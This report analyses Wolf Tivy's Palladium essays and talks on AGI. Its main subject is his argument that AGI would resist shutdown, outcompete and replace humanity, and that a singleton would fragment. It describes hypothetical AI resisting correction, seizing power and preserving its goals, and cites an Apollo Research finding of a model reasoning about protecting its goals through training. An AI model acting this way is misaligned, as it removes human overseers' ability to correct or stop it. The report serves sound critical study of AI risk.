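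Most of Tivy's writing on artificial intelligence is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. A singleton is a single agent or unified body that controls the world at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined that word in 2005, according to Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), and Tivy thinks most hopes for safe AGI implicitly depend on one.

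### Interviews in 2019 and 2020

AI came up early on Palladium's podcast. In June 2019 Tivy and Bennett interviewed Nick Cassimatis about AGI, unemployment and the state of AI research. Cassimatis was a former tenured professor of AI who had founded a software company.

Six weeks later Tivy published a long interview with Jaan Tallinn, Palladium's *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’* (2019). Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, had spent ten years funding work on the dangers of AI. Tivy's introduction already outlined his later position. He argued that people run the world because they are the most intelligent force in it. They can correct or shut down a machine weaker than themselves, but a stronger one would have to be "stably benevolent", because nobody could fix it afterwards. He thought a dangerous machine would be much easier to build.

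Tallinn wanted governments to prepare to regulate AI, but not to regulate it yet. He suggested watching computing power, because algorithms are easy to hide, while satellites can spot large collections of processors and the energy they use. If AI started to get out of control, governments could regulate computing power much as they regulate nuclear material. His median guess was that AGI would arrive sometime in the 2040s, barring other disasters, though he put the chance of it arriving within ten years at more than 1%.

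Tivy turned this into a question about government. He said that a state might have to take charge of AGI, as the United States took charge of the atomic bomb, or else prevent anyone from building it. Either would require institutions that could understand the situation and act on it, and he doubted that the existing ones could do this. Palladium's programme of reform might therefore have to succeed before AGI arrived. Tallinn thought it was "pretty much hopeless" to get governments up to speed if AGI was ten years away, but that slow reform could be very valuable if it was fifty or seventy years away.

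Tivy was then less sure about alignment than he later became. He said he had no strong philosophical views on whether it was possible even in principle. Tallinn suggested programming an AI to work out what people want, so that its makers would not have to specify it. Tivy replied that this would raise similar problems, though perhaps fewer.

In January 2020 Tivy discussed AI strategy on the podcast with Pasha Kamyshev, who had just written an article about it. According to Palladium's summary, they worried that people were building "digital totalitarianism" without knowing how to reconcile it with a good society. This danger comes from the people who control the machines, whereas Tallinn had mainly feared machines that nobody controls. Tallinn returned that June to talk with Tivy and Milton in Palladium's *Digital Salon with Jaan Tallinn* (2020).

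None of the articles Palladium lists under Tivy's name between the 2019 interview and August 2023 is mainly about AI. He covered related subjects instead. In a 2021 podcast, for example, he and Milton discussed how China and the West were both coming to govern through digital management.

### The case that AGI would replace people

Tivy's August 2023 essay opens with a dinner party of optimists, where he called AI "a very promising technological program that will probably kill us all". When another guest assured him that a machine is only a tool, Tivy asked what would happen if you got into a fight with your tool and could not win.

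Tivy's argument depends heavily on how he defines AGI. He argues that ordinary AI is software, which people have to run and repair. AGI would form its own view of the world, make its own plans, and be able to defend itself against anyone who tried to switch it off. This is more than the ability to do intellectual work, since a system could have that ability and never turn on its owners. Tivy says only that AGI could resist, but as the essay goes on he mostly assumes that some system eventually will resist.

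Tivy bases his case that AGI is possible on a conjecture from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field began. The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed there that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Tivy cannot prove this, but he points out that people in very different cultures have recognised intelligence as a distinct thing, and that science has mastered many once-mysterious things. Some mathematical definitions of ideal intelligence are uncomputable, meaning that no program could carry them out exactly, but he argues that human intelligence is only approximate too, so a program does not have to be perfect to beat it.

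Tivy thought engineers still lacked the key ideas for AGI, which might arrive the next day or take another twenty years. In 2023 he wrote that ChatGPT was not much closer to AGI than a garden rake. The AI agents built since then have made that judgement outdated.

The rest of the essay is about economics and power, and has little to do with malice. AGI systems could run mines, factories and robots in a closed loop that needs no human labour. People would probably help build it because it would be profitable. Eventually they would be left with roles that produce nothing, such as owning property and collecting taxes. Tivy thinks they might keep even those roles either by holding on to some real advantage in power over the machines or by building machines that want the best for them.

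He expects both to fail. Engineers usually make a system safe by switching it off when it goes wrong and trying again, which does not work if the system is smarter than they are and resists. A more intelligent system also finds more unforeseen ways to satisfy its goal. Using some AGI systems to police others would be like relying on mercenaries, who sooner or later notice that they hold the power. Automated factories can also control their internal conditions, so their owners' need for clean air and water would no longer limit pollution.

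Tivy bases this on a view of power that recurs in his writing on elites. He thinks a class keeps its position only while it can do something decisive, and that classes that cannot are always phased out. On this view, AGI could replace people slowly, without a surprise attack or an overnight leap in intelligence, so doubts about those scenarios do not affect his argument.

The historical rule is less reliable than he suggests. In its summary of a January 2022 podcast with Burja on how rising classes become elites, Palladium noted that elites are "surprisingly good at surviving the resulting turnover". Many aristocrats kept their land long after they had stopped leading armies. Tivy could answer that aristocrats and the people who displaced them ate the same food and married each other, and that AGI would have no such ties to us. That is a fair answer, but if AGI is that different, history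 is not much evidence for or against his view of it.

He ended the essay with a political choice, which was to replace humanity with AGI or to stop it.

### The AI Conclave

On 19 September 2023, Palladium's *Why are we hosting the AI Conclave?* announced a residential programme in Spain for all of November. Tivy and Matthew Ellison presented it with Skinner Layne of Wild Studios, the co-host. They described a "pop-up campus" by the Mediterranean for studying the biggest questions, with scholarships and full funding available.

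Searches found no report that the Conclave took place or that the organisers cancelled it. The announcement was the podcast's last episode, so there was no follow-up there. Tivy published essays on AI on 3 November, during the planned month, and on 1 December, the day after it ended. He did not mention the Conclave in either, though he may have had no reason to.

### An answer to Nick Land

In August, Tivy asked readers whether they wanted to replace humanity. His November essay, Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023), discusses people who want to do so.

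Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was fashionable in Silicon Valley at the time. Its supporters wanted to speed up technology, including AGI, and to keep any government from controlling the process. Tivy thought most of them had not faced what this meant. Some assumed that AI would turn out well because technology always had, while a few accepted that it meant human extinction and favoured it. He also described people at the big AI labs who expect their work to kill everyone but carry on because they cannot think of anything better to do.

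He attributed all this to a crisis of humanism, a term he uses for the belief that human value and agency are the foundation of philosophy. If machines become better than people at everything, including philosophy, a humanist seems forced to either freeze humanity as it is or give up on it.

Tivy thought that Land, the philosopher for whom he hosted the San Francisco party, had made the best case for acceleration. Land wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". According to The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, Land's ideas looked like a fringe obsession until technology billionaires and far-right thinkers adopted them.

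As Tivy explains it, Land thinks capitalism is already a kind of artificial intelligence. It consists of markets, company plans and engineering methods, and for now it runs on human brains. People created these things to serve their own purposes, but the system increasingly serves its own growth. Land also thinks competition drives intelligence upward throughout nature, so anyone who resists is siding with stupidity. He once called Tivy a "monkey socialist" for wanting the system to keep serving human purposes. Tivy now conceded that Land had been right about most of this.

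Tivy added his own evidence, citing bureaucracy, double-entry bookkeeping and the rule of law, which all replace personal judgement with a procedure. He sees full automation as the logical end of that habit. He admits that the procedures are often useful, but he overlooks how much agency they give ordinary people, who can plan their lives more freely when a judge has to follow the law.

Tivy uses Land's premises to argue against the accelerationists. He argues that if progress comes from competition among small, selfish agents, then that competition punishes people who devote themselves to the progress of intelligence in general. He adds that their help is unnecessary if AGI is going to win whatever anyone does.

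Tivy asked himself how he would design an operating system for a killer AI. He pictured something fast and powerful that offered as many choices as possible, and realised he would rather use it than anything designed for a "human". He concluded that people fear in AI the agency they have denied themselves. His advice was that people should turn themselves into the "unsafe superintelligence" they were afraid of, on however small a scale.

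This works well against fatalism, because the fact that something will happen is no reason to help it along. It is much less useful against the danger itself. Tivy counted worry about AI doom among the selfless dreams that drain people of their agency, but not wanting to be killed is a plainly selfish motive, and people who share it can often do more together than alone. In 2019 Tivy had wanted states capable of this kind of collective action, and only three months earlier he had asked his readers to make a political choice.

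### Why he thinks a singleton would fall apart

In December Tivy discussed the people who hope to make AGI safe. He traced their programme to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky's original idea was to build a friendly AI that would improve itself, take over the world as a "singleton" and prevent anyone from creating a dangerous AI.

Tivy supposes, for the sake of argument, that engineers give such a machine the right values. It would still have to keep those values and remain a single agent while it rebuilt itself and the world.

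He thinks it would fail partly because values depend on a picture of the world, and acting on them changes the world. Americans in the eighteenth century had a fairly clear idea of liberty, he argues, but its success has made it ambiguous and sometimes harmful. People cope by letting their values shift, but a machine built to guard those values must not let them shift. AI might even make the concept of a human person obsolete.

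Tivy also argues that a large agent has to divide up its work. Its parts do different jobs and sometimes have to test rival plans on a large scale, so each develops its own interests. An outside enemy would give the parts a reason to cooperate, but a singleton has no outside enemies. He expects the parts to compete and occasionally go to war, and war destroys any value that does not help to win it. He had already made almost the same argument about world government in "The Rise of the Garden Empires".

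His last argument comes from mathematics. MIRI's researchers had hoped to design agents that would provably keep their goals and cooperate with copies of themselves. They ran into results such as Kurt Gödel's proof that no consistent formal system powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. This makes it hard for an agent that relies on proof to certify a successor that reasons the same way. Tivy wrote in Palladium that MIRI had given up, and he took the failure as a sign that stable agency may be impossible.

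The standard reply is that a capable agent has reason to protect its goals. If an AI that wants as much forest as possible came to want something else, there would be less forest, so it should guard against a change in its goals. Tivy gives a version of this argument himself. He answers, in effect, that an agent can want to keep its goals and still be unable to.

He is right that these are different things. An AI could store exact copies of its goals and check them for damage, which people cannot do with theirs. But it could not learn from the copies whether a tank of engineered algae counts as forest, and similar questions would keep coming up as the world changed.

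Gödel's theorem supports his argument less well. It limits what a system can prove about itself, but an agent might keep its goals without proving that it will. Tivy had said in August that an uncomputable ideal of intelligence was no obstacle because an approximation would do, and the same might be true of stability. He could fairly reply that a singleton is supposed to last forever, and that even a small risk of drift adds up over a very long time. But a dangerous AI might need to keep its goals for only a few years.

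Some later evidence bears on whether AI systems try to protect their goals. In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that this language model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, and Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad ones. This fits the standard reply, but occasional reasoning by one model cannot settle Tivy's doubt about whether such efforts would succeed over the long run.

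### What danger is left?

In August, Tivy had written that AGI would probably kill everyone. His conclusion in December was darker: "If AGI works, it will cause human extinction." He reached this conclusion even though AGI might seem less dangerous if no AI can hold on to its goals, since a machine that set out to impose one aim on the universe would fall apart along the way.

The two essays are consistent because he makes an exception for survival. Agents that stop trying to survive and spread tend to disappear, so those goals are the most likely to last, though he thinks even they often break down. Nothing similar preserves an AI's concern for people once people are of no use to it. Many AI systems in conflict with one another would therefore still compete for energy and materials, and none could be relied on to leave any for us. The August argument requires only that machines be better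 than people at the work that gives people power, not that there be a singleton.

But instability could also help people. If large agents always split, an alliance of machines against humanity should split too, and some factions might want human allies. Weaker groups have sometimes, but not always, survived while stronger ones fought each other. Tivy's premises make extinction a serious possibility, but they do not justify the certainty of that sentence. They also give some reason to worry less that a single AI will permanently impose its values.

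Tivy's practical advice was milder than his conclusion. He thought it might be wise to slow the growth of computing power, an idea Tallinn had raised in 2019, and he wanted engineers to keep making AI systems more careful and less likely to resist correction. If humanity had to end, he thought a slower transition would preserve more of what people value. He expected friendship, play, taxes, war and religion to survive in some form among humanity's successors.

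His calm about this is partly religious. Yudkowsky regards human values as a lucky accident of evolution that would not arise again if we lost them. Tivy believes the process that produced them is itself good, so whatever is worth keeping in us will survive. He admits this is a leap of faith. It also gives little guidance to anyone deciding whether to build AGI, because it implies that whatever won would have deserved to win.

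### The 2024 talk

Tivy brought the essays together in a talk to Mormon transhumanists on 13 April 2024. He told them he had been Palladium's editor "this past fall", when he put together *Silicon Nemesis*, its print issue on AI. This suggests that he was still editor in late 2023 and may have stopped by the time of the talk.

In *Make Yourself Human Again*, Tivy (2024) disagreed with both those who doubt that AGI is possible and those who expect it to go well. He said he had belonged to the safety camp "for a while", which fits the tone of the Tallinn interview. He now thought its plans led to either an unworkable singleton or a totalitarian one, neither of which would be safe, though a slowdown might bring temporary relief. He agreed with most of the accelerationists' arguments, but said that even if God wanted acceleration, it did not follow that he should help.

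Tivy told the audience to stop worrying about AI and to "escape containment like a runaway AI" by rejecting the moral and ideological limits that others place on them. He admitted that someone who followed this advice might do something bad. That risk is more serious than he acknowledged, because the people building AGI could follow it too.

The talk is Tivy's latest statement on AI found for this report. As of August 2026, Palladium listed no articles by him after 9 April 2024, but he may have spoken or written about AI elsewhere, and his views may have changed.
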